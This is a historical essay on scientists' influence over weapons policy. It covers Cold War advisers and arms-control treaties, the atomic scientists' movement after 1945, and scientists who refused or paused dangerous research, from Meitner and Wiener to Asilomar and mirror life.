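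Bernstein's best-documented complaint, though, tends to support the larger argument of Wilson's book. Bernstein points out that Wilson omits a warning near the start of the 1965 report that deploying missile defences might be "to the long-term net disadvantage of the United States". Wilson should have mentioned it, but the panel warned against deployment and recommended more research, which is what he says such panels usually did.

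Bethe did consult for Avco, a company that built the heat-shielded vehicles in which warheads re-enter the atmosphere, but the money is harder to interpret than either side allows. Avco had an interest in showing that its warheads could get past a missile defence, so its money gave Bethe no obvious reason to support one. It did give him a reason to want missile defence to remain a threat, because that would keep up demand for better warheads, but there is no evidence that he thought this way.

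### Development without deployment

Wilson's argument is about a whole class of advisers, whom he calls R&D elites. He says in Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were* that they represented powerful institutions, including weapons contractors, and always wanted more research to make better weapons. Matias quotes his name for this outlook, the "doctrine of development without deployment". An adviser could tell the public that a system was not ready while telling the Pentagon to keep funding work on it. Publishers Weekly's *Strange Stability* (2025), a favourable review, notes that technical criticism suited this purpose, because a technical fault is also a reason for more research.

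The research could be very rewarding. Wilson's dissertation, *Insiders and outsiders* (2014), describes how consultants who studied lasers as weapons against missiles founded a new field of physics, nonlinear optics. The dissertation is gentler on arms-control experts than the book is, presenting them as both insiders and outsiders, who attended rallies with worried residents and criticised policy in Congress while also using their connections at the White House.

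In Wilson's account, the idea of strategic stability gave these advisers a respectable reason for what they already wanted. Strategic stability means that neither nuclear power has reason to strike first, even in a crisis. The usual way to achieve it is to put missiles in hardened silos and submarines, so that each side knows it could retaliate after an attack and need not hurry to fire. Wilson found that American strategists were recommending protected missiles before they talked about stability, so they cannot have derived the policy from the theory. The term also had more than one meaning at first. CISAC's *Disarmament, Arms Control, and Stability* describes how Jerome Wiesner, an engineer who later advised President Kennedy, wanted a system of controls that would keep correcting the arms race, while other strategists only wanted a steady balance of threats.

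Missile defence shows how flexible the idea was. Defending cities counts as destabilising, because a country that expects to survive retaliation may be more willing to attack, but defending missile silos counts as stabilising, because it protects the ability to retaliate. Garwin could therefore oppose Safeguard and still suggest in his letter that he would support a different system to protect many low-value targets. The reasoning is consistent, but it meant that an adviser who rejected one missile-defence system could nearly always recommend work on another.

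Wilson thinks the greatest harm was to disarmament. Advisers argued that nobody could verify it and that it would be unstable, since the first country to rearm would have a huge advantage. If two countries have a thousand bombs each, hiding ten more changes little, but if both have promised to keep none, a country that hides ten has a monopoly. Wilson replies that this argument was very convenient for the organisations the advisers represented, which is true but does not make the argument wrong.

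The argument, however, justifies keeping only enough weapons to make cheating pointless, perhaps a few hundred, which is far fewer than the United States built. In an extract from his book, Wilson quotes Gordon Dean, who had chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, as already asking in 1953 how much more deterrence hundreds of thousands of bombs would give than a few thousand. Advisers who concentrated on showing that zero was impossible said less about why the United States needed so many.

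### The treaties of 1963 and 1972

Two treaties are the strongest evidence for the insiders. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences to two sites each, with at most a hundred interceptors per site, and two years later they cut the limit to one site each.

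Bethe had worked for a test ban since early 1958, when he led a panel that told Eisenhower how well the United States could detect Soviet tests. That summer, experts from East and West met in Geneva and designed a worldwide network of detection stations. In November, the three nuclear powers stopped testing for almost three years. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista credits scientists who met across the Cold War divide with helping bring about both treaties.

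Bethe's conduct in these talks is also evidence of his honesty. A physicist at RAND who opposed the ban worked out that a country could muffle an underground test by exploding the bomb in a very large cavity. Bethe checked the calculation, found it correct and presented it to Soviet scientists in 1959, though it damaged the case for the treaty he wanted. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb* used Bethe and Teller in 1962 as its main example of scientists whose technical opinions rested on political judgements, but at least in this case Bethe did not let his politics decide his technical opinion.

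People with no government position to lose also pressed for a test ban. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing from more than 9,000 scientists, and parents were worried about fallout in milk. *Out of the Nuclear Shadow* (2015) describes how Pauling spent years writing, speaking and joining protests because he thought every citizen had a duty to take part in such decisions. Outsiders like him made President Kennedy want a ban, and insiders could tell Kennedy it was workable. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave both Kennedy and Khrushchev a further reason to want one.

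The treaty greatly reduced fallout but still allowed underground tests. American military leaders supported it on condition that the government maintain a vigorous underground test programme and fund the laboratories well. The United States carried out about twice as many tests after the treaty as before it. Wilson's thesis fits this outcome well but fits Bethe less well, because he wanted to ban all tests, which would have deprived the weapons laboratories of their most important experiments.

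Explanations of the 1972 treaty differ more. Emanuel Adler, another political scientist, argued in 1992 that American arms-control experts developed the idea that defences were dangerous, persuaded their own government of it and then helped spread it to Moscow. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had rejected the idea when McNamara and Johnson put it to him in 1967, so something changed Soviet minds within five years. James Cameron, a historian of missile defence, gives more weight to both superpowers' interest in preserving their joint dominance. Von Hippel defends Garwin against Wilson, but says in Peace Magazine's *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025* that public opposition to nuclear missiles in the suburbs forced Nixon to negotiate.

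These accounts are partly compatible. Residents forced the government to move the sites, and technical critics then brought the Senate to a 50–50 tie on Safeguard in August 1969, which the vice-president broke in the system's favour. Without physicists willing to testify, the vote would probably not have been so close. Nixon's supporters could argue that the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty because there was an American system to bargain over, in which case losing the vote served the critics' aims. Safeguard's only site became fully operational in the autumn of 1975, and the House voted within days to close it.

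The treaty also counts against the claim that these advisers always protected research. It banned developing and testing, as well as deploying, defences based at sea, in the air or in space. But it came too late to prevent one result of earlier research. Von Hippel explains in the obituary that each side's fear that the other might deploy a defence led to missiles with several warheads, which could overwhelm such a defence. The number of American strategic warheads more than doubled during the 1970s. Research on missile defence had therefore intensified the arms race though almost nothing was deployed, which is a serious objection to advisers who thought they could safely support research while opposing deployment.

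### How to tell influence from co-optation

An adviser's recommendations are better evidence of whether he has been co-opted than his pay and access, which almost every insider has. An adviser who recommends ending work that his own institution depends on is probably independent, whereas one whose objections always lead to another contract may not be, even if he is sincere. Historians can also compare his private and public statements, and check whether officials acted differently as a result.

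An adviser's willingness to lose the position also matters a good deal. In 1969 Garwin led a White House review of a planned supersonic airliner, and the panel advised the government to drop it. The administration kept the report secret, and Garwin testified against the aircraft in Congress. Joel Primack and von Hippel's *Advice and Dissent* (1974) records that the American Civil Liberties Union sued for the report on behalf of two environmentalists. Congress cut off funding for the aircraft in March 1971, months before the White House released the report. Nixon abolished the science advisory committee in 1973, and von Hippel connects this with Garwin's dissent. Garwin had shown his independence, but later advisers could not use the committee to restrain government projects.

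Officials can also use an adviser's reputation without taking his advice. When senators asked in 1969 which outside scientists had reviewed Safeguard, Deputy Defense Secretary David Packard named the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky. Panofsky then testified that he had advised nobody on the decision and had merely run into Packard at an airport. He could correct the record only because he was willing to do so in public, whereas Oppenheimer and Conant had agreed in 1950 to say nothing.

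By these standards, the barrier is the clearest failure of the three cases, since the government took the scientists' invention and ignored the restraint that was supposed to come with it. JASON's clearest success came much later. According to Physics Today, JASON showed that giving up all nuclear tests would harm American security no more than allowing very small, undetectable ones. President Bill Clinton relied on that finding in August 1995 when he backed a complete ban, against the wishes of officials who wanted to keep small tests.

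## What happened to the scientists' movement after 1945

Most of the scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb never advised a president, but in the autumn of 1945 many of them appealed to Congress and the public for controls on it. People listened to them because they had made the bomb, but many of the scientists still depended on the government they were trying to persuade.

### The fight over the May-Johnson bill

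Scientists' groups formed at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos soon after Hiroshima, but for two months they said little in public because the War Department had asked them not to. They began to speak out in October, when President Truman urged Congress to pass a bill that the War Department had helped write. The bill, sponsored by Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson, gave a part-time commission control of all nuclear materials, plants and technical information, and let military officers run its daily operations. According to Drueding's *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (2004), anyone who broke the bill's security rules risked ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine.

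May initially held one day of hearings, on 9 October, and heard only from the bill's supporters. Szilard protested and went to Washington to lobby, as did the chemist Harold Urey and Edward Condon, who had left Los Alamos over its security rules. May gave them a second day of hearings. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* lists the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and a large trade union federation among the groups that supported the scientists. Truman withdrew his backing for the bill, and in December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill for a civilian commission.

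The campaign also divided the scientists. On 11 October Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence sent a telegram supporting the May-Johnson bill. Herbert Anderson, who had worked with Fermi on the first reactor, wrote that his confidence in these leaders was shaken, and guessed that they had never seen the bill. Oppenheimer soon told a congressional committee that he did not know much about the bill. Drueding finds that the Los Alamos scientists were more willing to trust him than those at Chicago and Oak Ridge, who had worked under stricter secrecy.

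At the end of October the local groups founded a national one, the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists. Only six of the 23 delegates at its Washington office that November were 35 or older. By 1948 the federation had nearly 2,500 members, according to its *Our History*. Eugene Rabinowitch, the main author of the Franck Report, helped start a magazine, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, in December 1945.

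Truman signed McMahon's bill, the Atomic Energy Act, on 1 August 1946. It put a commission of five civilians in charge of American nuclear work, as the scientists had wanted. But Congress had tightened the bill after newspapers reported a Soviet spy ring in Canada that February. The Act made information about nuclear weapons and materials secret until the commission chose to release it. It allowed the death penalty for passing on such information in order to harm the country, and it required the FBI to investigate everyone the commission employed. The National WWII Museum credits the scientists with getting the secrecy rules relaxed, which is hard to reconcile with these provisions.

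### The plan for international control

The Federation's larger aim was to put atomic energy under international control. In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee on the subject under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, and the committee asked a group of consultants for a plan. Oppenheimer taught the other consultants the physics and drafted most of their report, which came out in March.

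The Acheson-Lilienthal Report started from the premise that inspectors could not reliably catch a country that secretly made bombs while running its own uranium plants. It therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority, which would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Countries could run power reactors on "denatured" fuel, which the authority would mix with another isotope of the same element so that nobody could make a bomb from it. The authority would spread its plants around the world so that no country would have all of them if the agreement broke down.

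Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that nobody could have drawn up such a detailed plan without a scientist. They also note that denaturing, which Oppenheimer had suggested, turned out not to work. The other committee members knew too little physics to question him.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present an American plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept much of the report but let private companies go on mining and refining uranium. He added swift punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. He also wanted to start by surveying Soviet uranium, while America kept its bombs until a later stage. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, objected that America was asking the Soviet Union to reveal its only two bargaining chips, its uranium supplies and the state of its research,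 before America decided whether to continue.

Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with countries first banning atomic bombs and destroying them within three months. He also insisted on keeping the veto. In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

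Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning it had more than one sufficient cause. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack, and historians doubt that Stalin would have accepted any form of control. Many American officials wanted to keep their monopoly and expected it to last for years, though the United States had only about seven bombs at the end of 1946.

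The scientists' mistakes probably did not decide the outcome. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, found that in 1946 the scientists put far more thought into civilian control at home than into the American plan for the world. According to Smithsonian Magazine (2023), their best hope of persuading Truman to keep negotiating was a publicity campaign that never had the money to go beyond radio and did not tell listeners what to do. That may be true, but American listeners had no way to put pressure on Stalin.

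### Frightening the public

The scientists mainly told the public how terrible an atomic war would be. Urey began an article in *Collier's* in January 1946 with "I write this to frighten you." Boyer (1998) shows in *Fallout*, a collection of essays on nuclear weapons in American culture, that the scientists used fear as a strategy. The office manager of the Chicago group advised one speaker to scare his audience a little and, incidentally, give them some science. Niels Bohr disliked this approach and wanted the scientists to talk about what countries could achieve by cooperating.

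People were afraid, but their fear did not have the effect the scientists had hoped for. After the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, most Americans supported building the hydrogen bomb. Rabinowitch wrote in the Bulletin in January 1951 that scientists had tried to frighten people into being rational and had instead frightened many into "abject fear or blind hatred". Boyer agrees, and traces the anti-Soviet mood of those years partly to the scientists' campaign. He may overstate their influence, since a Soviet bomb and a war in Korea would have frightened Americans anyway.

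Still, Rabinowitch had noticed that building the bomb gave the scientists only limited authority. The public had good reason to believe them about what a bomb would do to Chicago, but no special reason to believe them about how to negotiate with Stalin. Officials didn't trust their political judgment either. The diplomat George Kennan, who met some of them in August 1946, reported that they were politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens".

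### What the government could take away

Secrecy made it hard for scientists to win arguments with officials. General Groves told the public the Soviet Union was many years from a bomb, and people believed him because they assumed he knew the most secrets. Scientists who expected a Soviet bomb much sooner were right, but they could not publish everything they knew.

The government could also withdraw a security clearance, the permission to see secret information that physicists needed to work at a weapons laboratory. From 1947 scientists who had been active in the movement or on the political left found clearances harder to get. In March 1948 the House Un-American Activities Committee called Condon, by then head of the National Bureau of Standards, "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". It never proved anything against him, but he remained under suspicion for the rest of his career.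 Money mattered too, because by 1949 the armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission supplied nearly all the federal funds for physics at universities.

Physics World's *Atomic secrets and the red scare* reviews a history of these years by Jessica Wang, who thinks the scientists responded badly. In 1945 they had won by arguing in public. As the pressure grew, they tried to negotiate limited concessions in private, which seemed to help at first but led them to lose their influence over policy. Most of those under investigation insisted that they were loyal, without questioning whether the government should be testing their loyalty. By 1969 the Federation was getting by on about $7,000 a year.

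### The Oppenheimer hearing

Oppenheimer had kept quiet in public after Truman rejected his advice against the hydrogen bomb. In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had wanted the hydrogen bomb and disliked Oppenheimer. Strauss gave Oppenheimer the chance to resign quietly, but Oppenheimer asked for a hearing.

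A board of three heard Oppenheimer's case in April and May 1954. Nearly all the charges concerned Communist friends and relatives, most of whom the government had known about when it cleared him during the war and again in 1947. One charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. The commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, used secret files that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see, and the FBI was listening to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers.

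Robb did catch Oppenheimer in a lie. In 1943 Oppenheimer had invented a story for security officers to protect a friend who had told him of a way to pass information to the Soviet Union. Robb also used Hiroshima to challenge Oppenheimer's moral objections to the hydrogen bomb. He asked whether Oppenheimer had felt any scruples about the thousands of civilians who would die at the target he had helped to choose. "Terrible ones," Oppenheimer answered. But he had not opposed the bombing, so Robb could suggest that his scruples were selective.

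The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commission agreed by four to one on 29 June, the day before his consulting contract was due to expire. If the government had only wanted to stop hearing his advice, it could have let the contract lapse. Other advisers learned from the hearing that unwelcome advice could end a career.

The commission based its decision on his character and associations, including the lie, and dropped the charge about the hydrogen bomb. Defenders of the decision can cite this, but officials had known about the lie for years and kept using him. In December 2022 the Secretary of Energy annulled the decision because the commission had broken its own rules.

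The government can't put much pressure on people through security clearances they don't want, but it has other means, such as denying them passports. In 1952 the State Department refused one to Linus Pauling, who had never worked on the bomb.

### Rotblat and Pugwash

After leaving Los Alamos, Joseph Rotblat went into medical physics and gave up weapons work for good. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test, Bravo, scattered radioactive dust over a Japanese fishing boat. Rotblat used a Japanese scientist's measurements, and needed no security clearance, to work out that the bomb had produced far more radioactivity than the American government admitted. Gronlund (2023), in *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*, says press coverage of Rotblat's findings added to public anger about testing.

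In July 1955 Bertrand Russell published a manifesto, which Einstein had signed just before his death, asking scientists to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear war. Two years later Russell and Rotblat organised the first such conference in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Twenty-two people came from ten countries, including the Manhattan Project veterans Szilard, Rabinowitch and Weisskopf.

The scientists' movement had begun by trying to frighten the public, but the Pugwash conferences became a regular and mostly private channel between the two sides in the Cold War. Participants formally spoke for themselves, not their governments, though the Soviet government decided which of its scientists could attend. This made the Soviet scientists less free to speak but more useful, since some of them advised their leaders and could report back. Gronlund credits the meetings with preparing the ground for the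 1963 test ban. In 1964 a smaller Soviet-American group grew out of them, and its discussions helped convince Soviet scientists that missile defences would feed the arms race.

### Sakharov

Andrei Sakharov built weapons for twenty years and became a far more famous dissenter than Rotblat. He joined the Soviet hydrogen bomb project in 1948 and believed the world would be safer if both sides had the weapon. His doubts began with fallout, and in 1958 he estimated that every megaton exploded in the atmosphere would eventually kill about 10,000 people worldwide. In July 1961 he passed Nikita Khrushchev a note arguing against new tests, and Khrushchev told a room of officials that Sakharov should leave politics to the politicians. Sakharov then continued to work on the largest bomb ever tested, which the Soviet Union exploded that October.

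In 1968 an essay by Andrei Sakharov on peace and intellectual freedom appeared abroad, and the Soviet government removed him from secret work. He turned to defending political prisoners and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975, but the authorities would not let him collect it because he knew state secrets. In January 1980, after he criticised the invasion of Afghanistan, they sent him to live under guard in the closed city of Gorky. Mikhail Gorbachev let him return to Moscow in December 1986.

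Sakharov's standing as a weapons builder clearly helped him as a protester. It let him address Khrushchev, and it probably explains why the government waited twelve years to exile him while it sent lesser-known dissidents to labour camps. But while he was still in the weapons programme, his standing did not stop any test that Khrushchev wanted.

Sakharov is a poor precedent for someone who already thinks a weapon is dangerous and is deciding whether to work on it. He had no such objection in 1948, and he did not build bombs so that people would listen to him later. He was also one of thousands of Soviet weapons scientists, almost none of whom protested in public, so a person who plans to build first and speak out afterwards is more likely to stay silent. Rotblat is the better comparison, because he had doubts before he started. He contributed little to the bomb but had enough authority to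 campaign for another sixty years, and leaving probably did more for his reputation than staying would have.

### Campaigners who had never built a bomb

The historian Lawrence Wittner gives most of the credit for nuclear restraint to mass protest, and he counts three waves of it in *Disarmament movement lessons from yesteryear* (Wittner, 2009). Atomic scientists were prominent in the first, in the late 1940s. The second began in the 1950s over fallout. In Japan, more than 30 million people signed petitions against nuclear weapons after the Bravo test, and in America groups such as Women Strike for Peace campaigned against testing. The third wave, in the early 1980s, included the Freeze, an American campaign to halt the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. In 1982 voters supported it in nine of the ten states where it was on the ballot.

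Wittner's best evidence comes from officials who felt the public pressure. In 1956 Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the United Nations, complained that the atomic bomb had got "a bad name" and that this seriously inhibited the government from using it. McGeorge Bundy, who advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, recalled that fear of the public reaction, especially at home, kept the United States from using nuclear weapons in Vietnam.

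Wittner is less convincing when he credits the Freeze with turning President Reagan towards disarmament, because Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and offered Reagan much more than earlier Soviet leaders had. Boyer, who took part in the Freeze campaign, thinks Reagan undercut the campaign in 1983 by promising a defence against missiles.

Alice Kimball Smith wrote the standard history of the scientists' movement, *A Peril and a Hope*. She had ties to the movement herself, having worked on the staff of the Bulletin, and Drueding, who relies heavily on her book, finds it uncritical. But Smith rightly warned that if scientists present their political views as scientific facts and then contradict each other, the public has no reason to respect either side. This happened over the hydrogen bomb, when Bethe and Teller had equally good credentials and gave opposite advice.

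Mass campaigns needed experts to explain the effects of fallout and whether a treaty could work, but those experts did not need to have built bombs. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how to verify a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests. Frank von Hippel and Thomas Cochran, two American physicists who had never designed a weapon, worked with Soviet colleagues on a solution. In 1988 teams from both countries measured a test on each side's territory, using both of the disputed methods. Gronlund thinks the treaty was ratified in 1990 because of these few scientists.

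Having built the bomb gave scientists the most influence in 1945, when almost nobody else understood it. Their knowledge got them a hearing in Congress and let Oppenheimer write most of a plan for international control of atomic energy. That advantage shrank as other physicists learned the subject, while scientists who wanted to keep their clearances still had to be careful about what they said.

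Their work on the bomb also weakened any call to stop making it. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report would have let the United States keep making bombs until the new authority began operating, and the Federation did not ask its members to leave the weapons laboratories in the meantime. On 1 July 1946, seventeen days after Baruch presented his plan, the United States exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of empty ships at Bikini atoll. Scientists from Los Alamos helped run the test.

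## People who refused the work or stopped it

Some scientists refused to work on weapons, alone or in groups, and others stopped their own research because they thought it was dangerous. They are the comparison group for everyone who joined. People who join often say that somebody else would do the work anyway, and the outcomes of these refusals are the best test of that claim.

### Lise Meitner and the bomb

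Lise Meitner, who with her nephew Otto Frisch had worked out that uranium atoms could split, turned down an invitation to Los Alamos in 1943, according to *The Nuclear Option* in the Jewish Review of Books. The National Park Service quotes her as saying "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!" but dates the invitation to 1942, which is probably too early, since the laboratory opened in 1943.

Accounts differ on whether Meitner was offered a job. In *A Review Essay*, which discusses a biography by Patricia Rife, Goldstein (2000) writes that Meitner did not know about the project, though he has little doubt that she would have declined. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless somebody told her only the purpose of the work.

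If Meitner did refuse, she gave up the assistants and good equipment she would have had at Los Alamos, along with the company of Frisch and Niels Bohr. She had escaped from Germany in 1938 to a badly paid post in Stockholm, where she had no assistants and poor equipment. The project went ahead without her and was probably no slower, since Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had already done the most important calculation and many other nuclear physicists were willing to go. Newspapers linked her to the bomb anyway. Scientific American's *How Antisemitism and Professional Betrayal Marred Lise Meitner’s Scientific Legacy* describes stories in 1945 that called her its mother and said she had fled Germany with the secret in her handbag.

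Meitner was not a strict pacifist. She had worked as an X-ray nurse for the Austrian army in the First World War and thought Einstein's pacifism was out of touch. She blamed herself more for staying in Germany than for her work on fission. She told Otto Hahn that it had been a great moral wrong to stay in Berlin after 1933, because "staying had the effect of supporting Hitlerism". By that standard, refusing to make weapons is not enough, because even ordinary research can help a bad government.

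### Richardson and the weather

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker mathematician, gave up work that was much further removed from combat. He joined the British Meteorological Office in 1913 and began working out how to calculate the weather from the equations of physics. In 1916 he left to drive ambulances in France. He returned in 1919 but resigned the next year because the office had become part of the Air Ministry and he felt unable to work directly for the armed services, according to Ashford's *Richardson, Lewis Fry* (2004).

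MacTutor's *Lewis Fry Richardson* says that he was already permanently ineligible for university posts because he had been a conscientious objector. He instead taught at a training college in London and then ran a technical college in Paisley.

Richardson's resignation did little harm to weather forecasting, because his method needed computers that did not yet exist. In France he had spent more than six weeks calculating a six-hour forecast for a single place by hand, according to the Met Office's *Celebrating Lewis Fry Richardson and his legacy*. His answer was about a hundred times too large, because he had assumed that air pressure would keep changing for six hours at the rate it was changing at one moment. *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process*, a modern study with the same title as his 1922 book, compares this to watching a wave lift the sea by a metre in a second and predicting that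 the tide will rise by some 20 kilometres. Shorter time steps would have fixed the problem, but Richardson estimated that it would take 64,000 people to do the sums as fast as the weather changed.

The armed services paid for many of the early computers. *The First Compute Arms Race* (Yang, 2025) describes how a group funded by the US Navy made the first computer weather forecasts on ENIAC, a machine built for the Army, and published them in 1950. Sweden's weather office was sceptical, so the Swedish air force paid for daily forecasts instead. In September 1954, a year after Richardson died, the air force used them to predict the drift of simulated nuclear fallout during an exercise with 45,000 troops.

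Richardson gave up meteorology altogether in 1926. According to a popular story, he did so because he learned that his research into how gases spread was useful to designers of chemical weapons. Ashford instead attributes the decision to a plan Richardson had held since his student days, to spend the first half of his life on physics and then study living things.

Richardson spent much of his later life studying the causes of war. In his model of an arms race, a country's armaments, x, rise with its rival's, y, and with its grievances, g, and fall with the burden of paying for them. They change at the rate ky − ax + g, where k measures fear of the rival and a measures the burden. For two identical and equally armed countries, y equals x and the rate is (k − a)x + g. If fear outweighs the burden, both countries arm faster and faster. If the burden is greater, their armaments settle at g/(a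 − k). Richardson found that the model roughly matched the years before both world wars. He also compiled statistics on past wars, in which neither armed strength nor collective security stood out as preventing war. This finding was as awkward for supporters of preparedness as for people who had put their hopes in a league of nations.

### Wiener's letter

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had worked on weapons before he refused to. Technology and Society's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies* says that he developed a prototype of an automatic anti-aircraft gun during the Second World War. After the war, a guided-missile researcher at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of a wartime paper.

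In *A Scientist Rebels*, published in *The Atlantic Monthly*, Wiener (1947) refused a researcher's request for a paper. He wrote that the scientists who built the atomic bomb had given unlimited power to the people they least trusted to use it, and that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain. He admitted that his protest was only "pro forma", because the researcher could get the paper from the government. But he said he did not expect to publish anything more that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

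He was mistaken about one of his reasons, which was that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians and could protect nobody at home. Armies were soon using them to shoot down aircraft, as his own gun was meant to do.

In the same month, Wiener cancelled a talk at a symposium on calculating machines because the military was paying for it, and the cancellation made national news (Strand, *The ‘Rebellious Scientist’ Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut*). He took no grants from the Defense Department. He kept his chair at MIT and became famous in 1948 with his book *Cybernetics*, so the claim in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) that this stance in many ways short-circuited his career seems too strong. But he did give up a role in building the early computers, which depended heavily on military money. His friend John von Neumann accepted that money and ran the Princeton project behind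 the first computer weather forecasts.

Wiener used his freedom to warn the public, and by 1960 he was arguing that machines might outwit their owners because "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together" (quoted in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*). He had less influence over what was built than most of the people building computers, though he had more to say about the machines.

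### Two groups that turned down military money

A group's refusal might have more effect than that of a single scientist, who is easy to replace. The Society for Space Travel, a club of German rocket enthusiasts founded in 1927, had several hundred members and was launching rockets more than a kilometre high from an old ammunition dump outside Berlin. According to dynomight, the society was short of money in 1932 and arranged a demonstration for the army. The launch failed, but the army still offered a contract, which the society turned down after a fierce internal debate.

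The army then hired several of the society's most talented members, starting with Wernher von Braun, who was about twenty. In 1933 it offered to take over the society and provide good facilities and plenty of money if the work was secret and aimed at weapons. The society's leader, Rudolf Nebel, refused. The Gestapo closed the society in 1934, the government restricted civilian rocket research, and many more members followed von Braun to the army. By 1944 his V-2 rockets were falling on London and Antwerp.

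This may not have been a moral refusal. The society itself had approached the army, and its members may have objected mainly to losing control of their rockets. Whatever their motive, the society's vote could not bind people who wanted to build rockets but could not afford to do it on their own.

American academics made a much larger attempt in the 1980s. President Reagan's government had set up the Strategic Defense Initiative to develop the missile defence he promised in 1983. In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois, including Lisbeth Gronlund, then a graduate student, began collecting signatures to a pledge neither to seek nor to accept the programme's money. By May 1986 about 6,500 people had signed, including about 3,700 professors or senior researchers and more than half the faculty of the country's twenty leading physics departments.

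The programme did not run short of researchers. Its officials reported thousands of applications from universities, and most of the money went to companies and government laboratories, whose staff had not signed. Congress gave the programme about $1.4 billion for 1985 and more than $3.5 billion for 1989.

The signatures probably mattered more as evidence of opposition, because officials could no longer suggest that academic physicists supported the plan. Congress repeatedly approved less money than Reagan asked for, though the budget deficit gave it another reason to do so. Most signers also gave up fairly little. The program's money was new, so a physicist with other grants lost a chance to expand rather than a job.

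### The pause on recombinant DNA

Biologists had better results in the 1970s, when they stopped some of their own experiments. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The biologist Robert Pollack asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg put the experiment off. Within two years other researchers had found an easy way to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different species, and many laboratories would soon be able to do similar experiments.

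In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking biologists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. Several signers were leaders in the field and were stopping their own work. No laboratory is known to have broken the pause.

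The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the experiments could go ahead if the precautions matched the risk. Riskier work needed better-sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and a few experiments would have to wait. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of America's biological research, turned this agreement into binding rules for its grants. It relaxed the rules over the following years as the experiments proved safer than people had feared.

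Asilomar shows that scientists can stop promising work before anybody has been hurt. But the scientists there gave up little, because the pause was short and most of the research resumed. The organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended while their government was secretly beginning to use the new methods for weapons, including antibiotic-resistant bacteria. The pause therefore did not restrain the people most likely to do deliberate harm.

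### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* against making mirror life. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed, and life uses only one form of each. Its proteins are built from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms.

Living things often recognise an enemy by the shape of its molecules, so immune defences might miss a mirror bacterium, and the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. It would find less to eat, since much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness, but the scientists thought it might be able to live on nutrients that have no handedness. In the worst case it could spread through the environment and kill people, animals and plants on a huge scale.

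Some of the authors had wanted to build a mirror cell. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards one and stopped after studying the risks. The group thought that a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away. They asked researchers not to make one and funders not to pay for it, unless new evidence showed that it would be safe. They did not object to single mirror molecules, which may make good drugs because the body is slow to break them down.

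Deciding where to stop on the way to a mirror cell is the hard part. In 2022 a Chinese team led by Ting Zhu made a mirror version of a large enzyme and used it to produce long strands of mirror RNA, including those needed for a ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. A working mirror ribosome would make mirror drugs much cheaper but also remove one of the biggest obstacles to making a mirror bacterium. Researchers debated limits on this work at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025. In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cited mirror life as one reason for moving its Doomsday Clock closer to midnight, and complained that governments still had no plan for it.

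Researchers have heeded the warning so far, but it has not really been tested, because nobody yet knows how to make a mirror bacterium. It will be tested when someone does, and when the last steps look profitable.

### When refusal worked

Coordination among the few people able to do the work has the best support. It appears in the 1974 pause, in the case of mirror life so far, and in the spring of 1940, when American physicists withheld the measurement that might have led German scientists to graphite. A shortage of experts alone was not enough. Few people in Germany knew how to build a liquid-fuelled rocket in 1932, but the army could hire them one at a time.

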